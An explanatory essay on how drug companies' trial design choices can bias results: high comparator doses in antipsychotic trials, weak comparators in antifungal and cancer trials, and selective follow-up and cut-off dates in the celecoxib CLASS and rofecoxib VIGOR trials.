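Complaints about doses predate the antipsychotic study. *A study of manufacturer-supported trials of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Rochon and colleagues, 1994) examined 56 manufacturer-linked trials of these drugs for arthritis. The company's drug was reported as equal to the comparison drug in 71 per cent of the trials, better in 29 per cent and worse in none. Of the 22 trials that reported one drug as less toxic, the less toxic drug was the company's in 19, but only 12 of the 22 had data to support the claim. Breault and Knafl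 (2020), in *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research*, report that when the two drugs' doses were not equivalent, the company's drug usually had the higher one. A higher dose can make a painkiller look stronger, but it should also cause more side effects, so the claims of lower toxicity are odd. Doses are also at issue in company trials of statins, which lower cholesterol.

The longest dispute concerns haloperidol, the older drug that companies usually tested their new antipsychotics against. Safer counted at least eight trials, sponsored by three companies, that gave haloperidol at a fixed dose of 20 mg a day or at an average above that, when the customary dose was 4 to 10 mg. Doses that high almost guarantee that the new drug will cause fewer movement side effects than haloperidol.

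It is harder to say whether high doses also made haloperidol look less effective. Safer cites a 2000 meta-analysis in which symptoms responded less well to doses above 12 mg than to lower ones. In *Second-generation versus first-generation antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia*, a meta-analysis of 150 double-blind trials, Leucht, Corves and colleagues (2009) found no clear pattern in efficacy. But only 12 of the trials used 7.5 mg or less, so the analysis provided little evidence about the efficacy of properly dosed haloperidol. Higher haloperidol doses usually caused more movement side effects, but the new drugs caused fewer even when the haloperidol dose was low. The new drugs' advantage on movement was therefore real, although high haloperidol doses probably exaggerated it.

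The high doses of haloperidol in old trials still make it difficult to work out what the right dose was. Furukawa and colleagues estimate that the drug's benefit levels off at 8 to 12 mg, but they have very low confidence in the figure because only 22 per cent of the patients on haloperidol received less than 10 mg. They suggest starting at around 4 mg. Another dose analysis, *Positive and Negative Symptoms Changes in Schizophrenia Patients on Antipsychotic Treatment*, suggests why the estimate may be too high. Trials that compared a single haloperidol dose with a placebo almost always used 10 mg or more. Leaving those trials out lowered the estimated best dose to about 7.5 mg for positive symptoms and 6 mg for negative ones.

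The question matters most where money is short. *Is there enough evidence to stop using available and accessible antipsychotics* (Carreño Glaria, Keane and colleagues, 2025), a review by Médecins Sans Frontières staff, compared haloperidol with olanzapine. It found no significant difference in relapse or in patients' overall state, although the confidence interval for overall state only just included no difference.

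### Do real differences remain?

The abstracts Heres collected contradict each other much more than the underlying results do. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants. It extracted the same measure from every trial, the change in total score on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (which runs from 30 to 210), so companies could not choose which result to emphasise. Neither dose nor trial length had a significant effect on the differences between drugs, and leaving out the company-sponsored trials did not change the findings. Olanzapine beat aripiprazole by 5 points in two trials that aripiprazole's maker had paid for.

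Sponsorship significantly affected the result only in comparisons of clozapine with risperidone. Dose also seemed to matter in these comparisons. Clozapine was not significantly better than risperidone overall, but it was 6.6 points better in the two trials where its average dose exceeded 400 mg. Both findings would make sense if sponsors influenced the result through the dose, but they rest on very few trials.

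Davis, Chen and Glick reached a similar result for new drugs against old ones in *Issues that May Determine the Outcome of Antipsychotic Trials* (2008). In 124 trials, sponsorship did not influence the measured efficacy, though companies' articles may have drawn more favourable conclusions than the data supported. Tamar Oostrom did find a large sponsorship effect in psychiatric drug trials, but recorded doses explained little of it.

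Much of the 90 per cent therefore probably came from what authors chose to emphasise in their abstracts, and less of it from doses. But with only a few trials for most pairs of drugs, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect of dose or funding. It also covered symptoms rather than side effects, where the harm from high doses is clearest. The evidence is not fully independent either, because John Davis and Stefan Leucht both worked on the 2006 study and on several of the later analyses.

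Disputes about dose also arise in independently funded trials. In the first phase of CATIE, a large trial paid for by the US government, patients stayed on olanzapine longer than on the other drugs. The Carlat Report objected that olanzapine had an unfair advantage because it was given at a much higher dose than the other drugs, according to FDAnews' *Report Asserts That NIMH Trial Results Were Biased*.

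Trial design also affects how much patients improve on a single drug. Rotella, Falone and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of differences in trial design on estimates of efficacy*, compared 13 trials in which olanzapine was the drug under test with 12 in which it was the comparator. Patients on olanzapine improved by about 10 points more when it was the drug under test, though its dose did not differ significantly between the two sets of trials. The difference in improvement was associated with sicker patients at the start and longer trials. This makes it risky to compare olanzapine's result in one trial with another drug's result in a different trial. It doesn't show that either set of trials was unfair to olanzapine's rivals, because both groups within a trial have similar patients and the same length of treatment.

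A recent Chinese trial avoids that problem by testing seven drugs side by side. Psychiatric News' *Are Antipsychotics Equally Effective for Acute Schizophrenia?* reports that researchers randomly assigned 3,067 hospital patients to six weeks on one of five second-generation drugs or one of two older ones, haloperidol and perphenazine. Olanzapine and risperidone reduced symptoms most. Both were significantly better than aripiprazole, quetiapine and ziprasidone, but neither was significantly better than the two older drugs. All the patients were Han Chinese and aged 18 to 45, so the ranking might differ in other patients. The article gives neither the doses nor the source of funding, so readers can't tell from it whether the trial was free of company influence.

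The broadest evidence is a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons between drugs with indirect ones (if A and B have each been tested against C, those results help compare A with B). *Comparative efficacy and tolerability of antidopaminergic and muscarinic antipsychotics for acute schizophrenia* (Schneider-Thoma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 256 double-blind trials with 58,948 participants for its main result. Every drug beat placebo, by 0.23 to 0.90 standard deviations. Clozapine, amisulpride, olanzapine and risperidone were each more effective than at least three other drugs. Public bodies in Germany and China funded the analysis, but the company trials it includes may still be biased, and the researchers have only low to moderate confidence in the estimates.

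Small to medium differences in efficacy do seem to be real. The 2009 head-to-head analysis, the Chinese trial and the network meta-analysis all place olanzapine and risperidone near the top. In the head-to-head analysis, olanzapine was 8.3 points better than ziprasidone but only 1.9 points better than risperidone. Modest choices of dose, patients or emphasis could reverse a 1.9-point gap, and Lilly and Janssen each kept winning comparisons of olanzapine and risperidone. Ziprasidone's larger deficit was harder to hide. Vedantam reports that ziprasidone lost to olanzapine in both of Lilly's trials and in one of Pfizer's two.

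The drugs differ more clearly in their side effects. In the Chinese trial, 95 per cent of patients on risperidone had raised prolactin, compared with 10 per cent on aripiprazole, and the risk of weight gain on olanzapine was about 1.5 to 3 times that on the other drugs. A company can therefore do much to make its product look better than a similarly effective rival by choosing which side effects to measure, and at what dose.

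## Weak comparators in antifungal and cancer trials

Most of the antipsychotic trials compared the sponsor's drug with an effective rival at a questionable dose. A sponsor can gain more by choosing a rival treatment that does little for the patients in the trial. The best-documented example is a group of trials of fluconazole, Pfizer's antifungal drug, in people with cancer.

Chemotherapy often leaves patients short of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria and fungi. Fungi can then cause fatal infections of the blood or lungs, so doctors give antifungal drugs as a precaution or when a fever persists. The established drug was amphotericin B, usually given intravenously.

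### Fluconazole against a drug the body barely absorbs

Helle Krogh Johansen and Peter Gøtzsche, of the Nordic Cochrane Centre, wanted to pool all the trials that compared the two drugs. They found 12 reports, with 2,919 patients, but at first refused to pool them because, as they explained in *A meta-analysis that wasn't because of inappropriate trial design and reporting*, the design and reporting favoured fluconazole. They suspected undue influence from Pfizer, which was thanked for its support in seven of the nine articles.

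Johansen and Gøtzsche (1999) pooled the trials comparing fluconazole with amphotericin B in *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents encountered during meta-analysis*. They reported that 79 per cent of the patients assigned to amphotericin B were to take it by mouth. The gut absorbs very little of the drug, so little of a swallowed dose reaches an infection in the blood or lungs. Amphotericin B owed its reputation to intravenous treatment, which doctors used in four of the five trials that had compared it with a placebo, covering 86 per cent of the patients in those trials. A reader told that fluconazole had matched "amphotericin B" would naturally think of the injected drug.

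Three large trials, with 43 per cent of all the patients, each gave one group fluconazole, one amphotericin B and one nystatin, an older drug. The articles reported results for amphotericin B and nystatin only in combination, as "polyenes", the chemical family to which both belong. Specialists already regarded nystatin as ineffective for these patients, and two of the three articles themselves described it as a poor drug. Johansen and Gøtzsche pooled three other trials and found nystatin no better than a placebo.

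Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and serious infections develop in 10 on fluconazole, 10 on amphotericin B and 20 on nystatin. Fluconazole and amphotericin B are equally good. But combining the two polyene groups, amphotericin B and nystatin, gives 30 infections in 200 patients, or 15 per cent, which makes fluconazole appear to reduce infections by a third. Every infection is counted correctly, but readers would need the separate figures to see that the difference comes entirely from nystatin.

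Johansen and Gøtzsche asked for those figures and did not get them. They also could not establish whether some patients appeared twice, once in a single-hospital report and again in a report covering several hospitals. Of the 11 investigators who replied, two said the manufacturer had the data, and two had lost access to their data when they changed jobs. The New York Times' *Drug Research Reports Seen As Often Misleading* (1999) reported that Pfizer had helped with 12 of 15 studies, through grants, statistics or in other ways, and that the company declined to comment to the journal. A Pfizer spokeswoman told the newspaper that she had no figures for the separate trials and could not say why they were designed as they were.

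Despite these advantages, fluconazole had about the same effect as the comparator drug across 13 trials. Because the comparator is barely absorbed, this result may mean that fluconazole did not have much effect.

In *Amphotericin B versus fluconazole for controlling fungal infections in neutropenic cancer patients*, Johansen and Gøtzsche (2014) reviewed 17 trials with 3,798 patients, of whom 381 died. They found no significant difference between the drugs, but the confidence intervals were wide, and they concluded that the drugs' relative merits could not be judged from these trials. They still recommended injected amphotericin B because it was the only antifungal drug shown to reduce deaths, and they called for a large new trial independent of sponsors.

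### A partial defence, and a second Pfizer drug

Doctors had a reason to prescribe oral amphotericin B that did not depend on Pfizer's trials. Many dangerous fungi live in the gut, and a drug that stays there might keep them from spreading. Some European doctors were still using it years later. *Primary antifungal prophylaxis* (2007), a set of European recommendations, lists non-absorbable amphotericin B at 18 to 25 per cent in its figures on preventive drugs, depending on the type of patient, and fluconazole at 55 to 57 per cent. A trial comparing fluconazole with oral amphotericin B could therefore help a doctor who was already prescribing the oral drug, but not one choosing between fluconazole and injected amphotericin B.

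Fluconazole did well in a fairer comparison described in *Antifungal Therapy in Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplant Recipients*. In that trial, 317 patients who still had a fever after at least four days of antibacterial treatment received either intravenous fluconazole or intravenous amphotericin B. Treatment succeeded in 68 per cent of patients on fluconazole and 67 per cent on amphotericin B. Drug-related side effects occurred in 13 per cent of patients on fluconazole and 81 per cent on amphotericin B. With so few patients, the true difference in success rates could be about 10 percentage points in either direction, but many doctors would accept that uncertainty to avoid so many side effects.

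The gap in side effects depends partly on how staff give amphotericin B. Johansen and Gøtzsche object that the trials they reviewed did not use it under the best conditions. Doctors can reduce reactions to the drug by infusing it slowly and giving other medicines first, and can protect the kidneys with extra fluid and minerals. None of the trials was blinded, so doctors who expected side effects from amphotericin B may have stopped it sooner.

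In *Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole*, Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche (2006) examined two large trials of voriconazole, a newer antifungal. One compared it with standard amphotericin B for invasive infections with the mould *Aspergillus*, and planned 84 days of treatment. Its protocol did not require the precautions described above. Patients stayed on voriconazole for an average of 77 days and on amphotericin B for 10. Jørgensen and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful comparison of the two drugs. The precautions might have let patients stay on amphotericin B longer, so they matter even more if the trial is defended as measuring a real drawback of the drug, that most patients cannot take it for long.

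The other trial tested voriconazole against a stronger comparator, a lipid formulation of amphotericin B that is easier to tolerate. Voriconazole failed to show non-inferiority by the trial's own criteria and was significantly worse in the planned analysis. The abstract nevertheless called it "a suitable alternative", so readers needed the full paper to learn what the fair comparison had shown.

Jørgensen and colleagues took a random sample of articles that cited the *Aspergillus* trial and found 18 that discussed its main conclusions. None criticised the design, though one mentioned that others had worried about the unequal treatment times, then added that most clinicians had welcomed the result. Gøtzsche and Johansen worked on all these critiques, so the antifungal case depends heavily on one group's judgment of what good treatment was. But any reader can check the treatment times and the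 pooled polyene groups in the trial articles.

### Control arms in cancer trials

*Analysis of Control Arm Quality in Randomized Clinical Trials Leading to Anticancer Drug Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Hilal, Sonbol and Prasad, 2019) covers approvals between January 2013 and July 2018. Of 95 approvals based on randomised trials, 16 (17 per cent) relied on a trial whose control group received suboptimal treatment.

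They judged each control arm by the guidelines and published trials available a year before recruitment began. They counted an arm as suboptimal if doctors could not use a treatment recommended at that time, or if earlier randomised trials had shown the chosen treatment to be worse than an available alternative. Most of the 16 trials used a drug known to be inferior, or barred doctors from combining the control drug with another. Some let doctors choose among several control treatments but excluded the best one. One trial gave patients more of a treatment they had already received, although repeating it was known not to help.

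Hilal and colleagues judged each comparator by the standard of care when the trial began. This answers the most common defence, that standards change during a long trial, because a company that chose the best treatment of 2013 is not faulted if a better one arrived in 2014. Their figure of 17 per cent therefore leaves out trials whose comparator was good at the start but outdated by the end. Those trials are just as hard for a doctor to use when deciding what to prescribe.

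A comparator can become weak while a trial is still recruiting, as happened in a trial of ibrutinib, a pill for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. *Ibrutinib as Initial Therapy for Patients with Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Burger et al., 2015) compared it with chlorambucil, an old chemotherapy pill, in 269 older patients. Ibrutinib cut the rate of progression or death by 84 per cent. But during recruitment, *Obinutuzumab plus Chlorambucil in Patients with CLL and Coexisting Conditions* (Goede et al., 2014) reported that adding an antibody to chlorambucil lengthened the time before the disease progressed from about 11 months to 27.

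*Ibrutinib Regimens versus Chemoimmunotherapy in Older Patients with Untreated CLL* (Woyach et al., 2018) later compared ibrutinib with a stronger treatment, a combination of chemotherapy and an antibody. Ibrutinib still reduced the risk of progression or death, but by a smaller amount, 61 per cent, and overall survival did not differ significantly. The two trials enrolled different patients, so the comparator may not explain all of the change. The first trial correctly showed which drug was better, but it was a poor guide to how much a patient would gain over the best alternative.

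There can also be regulatory and geographic reasons for using a weak comparator. A regulator may ask for a placebo group, because beating a placebo is the clearest proof that a drug works. Large cancer trials also recruit in many countries, some of which cannot afford or have not approved the newest treatment, so a control treatment that is the best available in one country can be well below the standard in another. This becomes a problem when a company uses the result to win approval in the richer country, where doctors are choosing between the new drug and a better treatment than the one it was tested against.

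Uneven access also matters after the trial treatment stops working. Cancer patients whose disease progresses usually move on to another drug, so a trial that measures survival compares whole sequences of treatment. Suppose doctors already use a drug as the second treatment, and its maker wants to show that it should come first. Patients in the control arm should then receive it when their disease progresses. In an invented case, 60 of 100 patients are alive after five years if they get the drug first, 58 if they get it second and 45 if they never get it. The trial shows a gain of 2 patients in 100 if all control patients can get the drug when their cancer progresses. If none can, it shows a gain of 15, which measures the benefit of getting the drug at all rather than of getting it early.

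Switching control patients to the new drug is not always right, because it can hide a real benefit if nobody has yet shown that the drug works at any stage of the disease. Sponsors also have limited control over what distant hospitals do after a patient's cancer progresses, although they can pay for the drug.

### Does funding predict the comparator?

Individual cases cannot show whether companies choose weak comparators more often than other funders do. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (Gazendam, Slawaska-Eng and colleagues, 2022) examined 157 trials of biologics, which are medicines derived from living organisms, such as antibodies and vaccines. The trials were published in three leading medical journals from 2018 to 2020. There was no active comparator in 79 of 116 industry-funded trials (68 per cent), against 17 of 35 trials without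 industry funding (49 per cent). The article's text gives the industry figure as 78 per cent, but the reported p-value of 0.035 fits the counts in its table, which are the ones used here.

Industry-funded trials also reached a positive primary outcome more often (85 per cent against 67 per cent). The gap was no longer significant once Gazendam and colleagues analysed trials with an active comparator separately from the others. That would fit with comparators explaining part of the sponsorship effect. But the groups were small, and the percentages reported for them are inconsistent with the overall percentages, so the analysis is weak evidence.

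The association is stronger for levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug. *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy* (Balestrini, Puliti et al., 2026) reviewed 25 trials that included children. Eight of the 11 industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, while 10 of the 12 independent trials compared it with an active treatment (p = 0.006). Two trials did not report their funding.

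Much of this pattern has an ordinary explanation. Companies mostly tested levetiracetam as an add-on, in patients who continued their existing drugs. A placebo is a sensible control there, since nobody goes untreated. Independent researchers mostly tested it as the only drug, where a placebo would leave patients with epilepsy unprotected. Sorting the trials by use, from the characteristics that Balestrini and colleagues list, gives these counts:

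| Trials with a placebo or no added treatment as control | Levetiracetam as add-on | Levetiracetam alone |
|---|---|---|
| Industry funding | 7 of 7 | 1 of 4 |
| Independent funding | 2 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Little difference remains within each column, though the numbers are tiny. Most of the trials before 2020 had industry funding and most of the later ones did not, as one would expect if companies run the trials needed for approval and academics later ask how the drug compares. Funding therefore predicted the comparator mainly because companies and academics studied different questions. But sponsors also choose which questions to study. The company could have paid for more trials comparing levetiracetam as a first treatment with older drugs, and it had less reason to do so once the drug was selling.

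### When companies do test against a rival

Requiring head-to-head trials would not remove the problem. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco et al., 2015) examined 319 such trials published in 2011. Companies funded 182 of them, and these enrolled 82 per cent of the patients. The odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Of the 57 industry-funded trials designed to show non-inferiority or equivalence, 55 succeeded.

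A success rate of 96 per cent does not prove that the designs were rigged, because a company has usually seen smaller trials before it pays for a large one, and a new drug that closely resembles an old one should be about as good. Whether it is ethical to run trials with such predictable results is a separate dispute. But a weak comparator helps a sponsor most in a non-inferiority trial, because the new drug does not have to beat it. Only three of the 182 trials had funding from companies with truly opposing interests in the result, so the rest lacked the usual check on a sponsor's choice of comparator.

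### How far a prescriber can go wrong

The epilepsy drug levetiracetam shows how a sound trial can leave a doctor with the wrong impression. In trials against a placebo or no added treatment, it freed about 11 more patients in every 100 from seizures. That finding is valid and useful for a child whose present drugs are failing, but a doctor treating a newly diagnosed child needs to know whether levetiracetam works better than the older drugs. Against active treatments, it freed about 2 fewer patients in 100 (interval from 6 fewer to 1 more), and about 5 fewer in the comparisons at low risk of bias, which came from two British trials published in 2021. By 2022 levetiracetam was the second most used epilepsy drug in the world, according to sales data cited by Balestrini and colleagues.

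Those prescriptions may have been justified. Levetiracetam interacts with few other medicines and is easy to dose, and some older drugs can harm a developing foetus, so a doctor might accept slightly worse seizure control in return. But the doctor could not learn from the placebo trials how much control the patient would give up.

The harm from a misleading trial depends on how the new drug compares with the best alternative, which a trial with a weak comparator doesn't measure. The later trial of ibrutinib found that it was better than the alternative. Levetiracetam as a first treatment was probably worse, by a few patients in 100. Seventeen trials of fluconazole and injected amphotericin B were not enough to show how the two drugs compare.

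## Trial length and cut-off dates: celecoxib and rofecoxib

A sponsor that picks a fair rival at a fair dose still has to decide how long to count events. That decision shaped the results of two large painkiller trials published in 2000. Older painkillers such as ibuprofen, diclofenac and naproxen block an enzyme called COX, which has two main forms. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, while COX-2 appears mostly where tissue is inflamed. A drug that blocked only COX-2 should therefore relieve arthritis pain without the ulcers that the older drugs cause.

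G.D. Searle, which became part of Pharmacia and later of Pfizer, brought one such drug to market, celecoxib (Celebrex), and Merck brought another, rofecoxib (Vioxx). Each company ran a trial of about 8,000 patients, Searle's called CLASS and Merck's called VIGOR, to show that its drug was easier on the stomach.

### How a short count can hide a harm

In an invented example, 2,000 patients take an old painkiller for a year and 2,000 take a new one.

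| Months | Stomach bleeds, old drug | Stomach bleeds, new drug | Heart attacks, old drug | Heart attacks, new drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 to 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 to 12 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| Total at 6 months | 22 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Total at 12 months | 32 | 23 | 12 | 26 |

A company that stops counting at six months can report 12 fewer bleeds and only one extra heart attack on the new drug. After a year, there are 9 fewer bleeds and 14 extra heart attacks. The six-month figures are correct, but a doctor can't learn from them what happens in the rest of the year, and people with arthritis often take painkillers for many years.

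Bleeds on the old drug become rarer over time because patients with sensitive stomachs tend to bleed early or stop taking it, and the patients who remain are less prone to bleeding. This happens in real trials too, and it makes late results harder to interpret.

The company could also run the trial for the full year but use two cut-off dates. If it counts bleeds up to month 12 and heart attacks only up to month 9, it can report 9 fewer bleeds and 6 extra heart attacks. The new drug then seems to prevent more serious events than it causes.

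### CLASS: two longer trials reported at six months

CLASS enrolled 8,059 people with arthritis in the United States and Canada. The article, which appeared in the journal *JAMA* in September 2000, described a single trial with three groups. It concluded that patients on celecoxib had fewer ulcers and ulcer complications than patients on the older drugs. But Searle had written protocols for two trials, both of which could last a year or more. Jüni and Dieppe (2004), in *Older people should NOT be prescribed ‘coxibs’ in place of conventional NSAIDs*, compared the protocols with the article:

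| | Protocols | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Celecoxib against ibuprofen in one trial and against diclofenac in the other | Celecoxib against the two older drugs in one trial |
| Main outcome | Ulcer complications: bleeding, perforation or obstruction | Ulcer complications, alone and combined with ulcers that only caused symptoms |
| Length | Up to 15 months (ibuprofen) and 12 months (diclofenac) | First 6 months |
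| Analysis | Celecoxib against both older drugs together, then against each one | Celecoxib against both older drugs together |

Reporting the trials as one is the least troubling of these differences. Witter (2000), who assessed CLASS for the FDA, noted in *Medical Officer Review* that Searle had specified in August 1998, a month before the trials began, that it would pool the two celecoxib groups.

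The change in length is more serious, because the FDA was worried about the later months. COX-2 helps ulcers to heal, so blocking it might lead to more complications in the long run, without the usual warning symptoms. The protocols called for measuring complications over a long follow-up for this reason, according to Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002) in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*

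Witter reported the following numbers of patients, leaving out a few whose events probably had nothing to do with the study drug because of when they began:

| | Celecoxib (3,987 patients) | Diclofenac (1,996) | Ibuprofen (1,985) | p-value, celecoxib against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complications, 6 months | 11 | 9 | 11 | 0.09 |
| Complications, whole trial | 17 | 10 | 11 | 0.45 |
| Complications or symptomatic ulcers, 6 months | 30 | 20 | 29 | 0.02 |
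| Complications or symptomatic ulcers, whole trial | 43 | 26 | 36 | 0.04 |

The celecoxib group was about as large as the two groups on older drugs combined. In the first six months, 11 patients on celecoxib and 20 on the older drugs had a complication. After that, six more patients on celecoxib had one but only one more on the older drugs did, which brought the totals to 17 and 21 by the end of the trial. The difference was not statistically significant at either point, though it appeared close at six months.

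When symptomatic ulcers were counted along with complications, celecoxib had a significant advantage at both points. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review, reports that the full data showed no advantage, which is right for complications alone but not when symptomatic ulcers are included. The advantage came from the comparison with ibuprofen, since celecoxib never did significantly better than diclofenac on either measure. According to Jüni and colleagues, the protocol allowed Searle to claim a difference only if celecoxib did better on complications than the two older drugs combined and than each of them separately. Changing the outcome therefore helped the article's conclusion at least as much as stopping at six months.

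The full data do not show that the drugs were equally safe either. In the diclofenac trial, 11 patients on celecoxib and 10 on diclofenac had complications, a risk ratio of 1.10. The confidence interval runs from 0.47 to 2.58, so celecoxib might have halved the risk or more than doubled it.

The choice of dose worked against the sponsor. Patients on celecoxib took 800 mg a day, two to four times the highest approved dose for arthritis, while those on the older drugs took ordinary doses. The FDA had asked for a demanding test of safety, according to G.D. Searle's *CLASS Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2001). A lower dose might have been gentler on the stomach. Witter thought the unequal doses confounded any conclusion from the trial.

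### Did dropouts make the later data unreliable?

The company argued in its briefing document that results from the later months were misleading because too many patients at risk of complications had left the trial. It said that patients at high risk of ulcers, such as the very old, left faster than others, so few people likely to bleed remained after six months. It also said that almost 10 per cent of the diclofenac group withdrew because of moderate or severe stomach symptoms, compared with 7.5 per cent in each of the other groups. If those patients were about to develop complications, their departure made diclofenac look safer than it was.

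To correct for this, the company estimated how many complications the missing patients would have had, using the rate among patients who had symptoms but stayed in the trial. This raised the six-month count from 9 to 16 for diclofenac and from 11 to 15 for celecoxib. After the adjustment, celecoxib was significantly better than each of the older drugs.

The problem the company described is real, and CLASS provides some evidence for it. Of the patients with two or more risk factors, 68 per cent left early, compared with 54 per cent of those with none. Patients with moderate or severe stomach symptoms also had complications about four times as often as other patients. Jüni and colleagues were therefore too dismissive when they wrote that there was no robust evidence that such symptoms raised the risk, although in some patients the symptoms may have been the start of the complication.

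But the argument does not justify stopping at six months. By then 43 per cent of the patients had left, including 82 per cent of those who would withdraw because of side effects, so the six-month results had much the same problem as the later ones. Jüni and colleagues add that withdrawals rose gradually, with no jump after the sixth month.

The argument also fits the ibuprofen results poorly. Patients on ibuprofen withdrew because of stomach symptoms no more often than patients on celecoxib, yet no ibuprofen patient had a complication after six months. Ibuprofen patients did withdraw more often for other reasons, mainly poor control of their arthritis, so a loss of high-risk patients may explain part of the difference.

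Witter also questioned how the company classified symptoms. The company counted 5 of the 17 celecoxib patients with complications as having moderate or severe stomach symptoms. Witter read the case summaries, included mild symptoms, and counted 12 patients with symptoms. On his count, symptoms were at least as strong a warning sign with celecoxib as with diclofenac, so withdrawals would have hidden complications in both groups. He concluded that withdrawals did not adequately explain the results.

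Even if the company was right, it could have published both sets of results and explained why it trusted the earlier ones. According to Jüni and colleagues, the full results were available when the authors submitted the article, but the authors did not mention them in the article or report them to *JAMA*.

Many doctors never learned of the omission. At a workshop in Switzerland in December 2001, most of the 58 physicians did not know of the trial's problems. The Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's web page for doctors, *Celecoxib (Celebrex®) Long-Term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS)*, describes CLASS simply as a six-month trial. Jüni and colleagues report that customers bought about 30,000 reprints of the article, and that celecoxib's sales grew from $2.6 billion in 2000 to $3.1 billion in 2001, though other marketing may explain the growth.

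### VIGOR: the comparator and the excluded patients

VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Its stomach results were much clearer than those of CLASS. Patients on rofecoxib had ulcers or complications less than half as often as patients on naproxen (ratio 0.46, interval 0.33 to 0.64), and the result for complications alone was similar.

The choice of naproxen as the comparator probably helped rofecoxib. Naproxen blocks both forms of COX, so it was a natural drug to test the theory against and was likely to harm the stomach. Diclofenac, one of the comparators in CLASS, acts more strongly on COX-2 than on COX-1. Jüni and colleagues suggest this difference is one reason rofecoxib had a clear advantage and celecoxib did not.

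VIGOR's heart attack results were hard to interpret because the trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen. There were 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. Either rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does, by making blood less likely to clot. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of these drugs, points out that VIGOR had no placebo group, which could have settled the question. The trial report favoured the explanation that naproxen was protective.

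To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, a risk ratio of 1.68, it would have had to prevent two in five. Jüni and Dieppe did not think naproxen could explain the excess. They also described how rofecoxib might cause clots. COX-2 helps make a substance that keeps blood from clotting, and COX-1 helps make one that promotes clotting, so blocking only COX-2 upsets the balance.

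Merck also decided which patients could take part. VIGOR excluded people with active, severe heart disease and did not allow low-dose aspirin, according to *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*. Excluding aspirin made scientific sense because it causes ulcers and can obscure a difference between two other drugs. In CLASS, which allowed aspirin, complicated ulcers were about four times as common in patients who took it with celecoxib as in those who took celecoxib alone, according to the US label reproduced in NDCList's *Adenomatous Polyp Prevention Studies*.

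But people who need aspirin are the most likely to have a heart attack. Some took part in VIGOR anyway. They accounted for about 4 per cent of the time that patients spent in the trial, but for 8 of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib. None of the patients on naproxen who needed aspirin had a heart attack. A trial with more patients who needed aspirin would probably have recorded many more heart attacks. Such patients are common in practice, and about 40 per cent of the patients in CLASS had a history of cardiovascular disease.

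The ban on aspirin may also have worked partly against Merck by making the harm easier to see. Aspirin might have prevented some of the clots that rofecoxib caused, so a trial that allowed it could have found a smaller difference.

### The three missing heart attacks

Merck stopped counting heart attacks for the VIGOR article on 10 February 2000 but continued to count stomach events after that date. Three patients on rofecoxib and none on naproxen had heart attacks after the cut-off, and the article's results left them out.

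In December 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published VIGOR five years earlier, issued a formal warning about the article. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*, calculated the results with and without the three heart attacks:

| | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, without the three | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
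| All patients, with the three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Patients who did not need aspirin, without the three | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| Patients who did not need aspirin, with the three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

Including the three missing heart attacks hardly changes the overall result. The excess was large and statistically significant without them, although the article gave only percentages and presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen. The omission mattered more for patients who did not need aspirin, because all three heart attacks were in that group. The article had concluded that these patients had a different risk from patients who needed aspirin, which would have reassured doctors treating people with healthy hearts. Curfman and colleagues called that conclusion misleading.

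The editors had known about the three heart attacks since 2001, but assumed that the authors had learned of them too late to include them. Then lawyers suing Merck obtained a memo dated 5 July 2000. It showed that at least two of the authors had known about the heart attacks more than four months before publication, and before they submitted the first revision of the article. The editors also found that someone had deleted data on heart and circulatory problems from the manuscript two days before its submission. A press report quoted in KevinMD's *Watergate for Merck?* (2005), a doctor's blog post, describes the deleted table as blank, which may make the deletion less damning.

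According to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ (2006), Merck replied that the three heart attacks happened after a preset cut-off date and so did not belong in the main analysis. Thomas Schnitzer and his co-authors on the trial defended the article on the same ground in a letter to the journal. Schnitzer also spoke about the dispute in Pharm Exec's *thought leader scientific expression*.

Setting a cut-off in advance is good practice because it stops a company from ending the count at a convenient moment, but it does not explain why heart attacks needed an earlier date than ulcers. According to Jüni and Dieppe, the trial's safety board had noticed an excess of heart and circulatory problems in an interim analysis and therefore recommended a blinded evaluation of such events. Merck could have set the date in advance of that evaluation but after the first signs of harm. Even with a cut-off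 for the main analysis, the trial's paper could still have mentioned the three later heart attacks separately.

### Which choices came close to concealment?

Using naproxen as the comparator and excluding patients who needed aspirin were design choices with scientific reasons behind them, and a reader who knew enough about the drugs could take them into account. The same is true of the pooling in CLASS.

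The earlier cut-off for heart attacks is harder to classify. The authors knew about three more heart attacks among patients taking their sponsor's drug and left them out of the article while they still had months to add them, which comes closer to concealment. The cut-off would have been an ordinary, if unwise, design choice if the article had given both dates and listed the later events.

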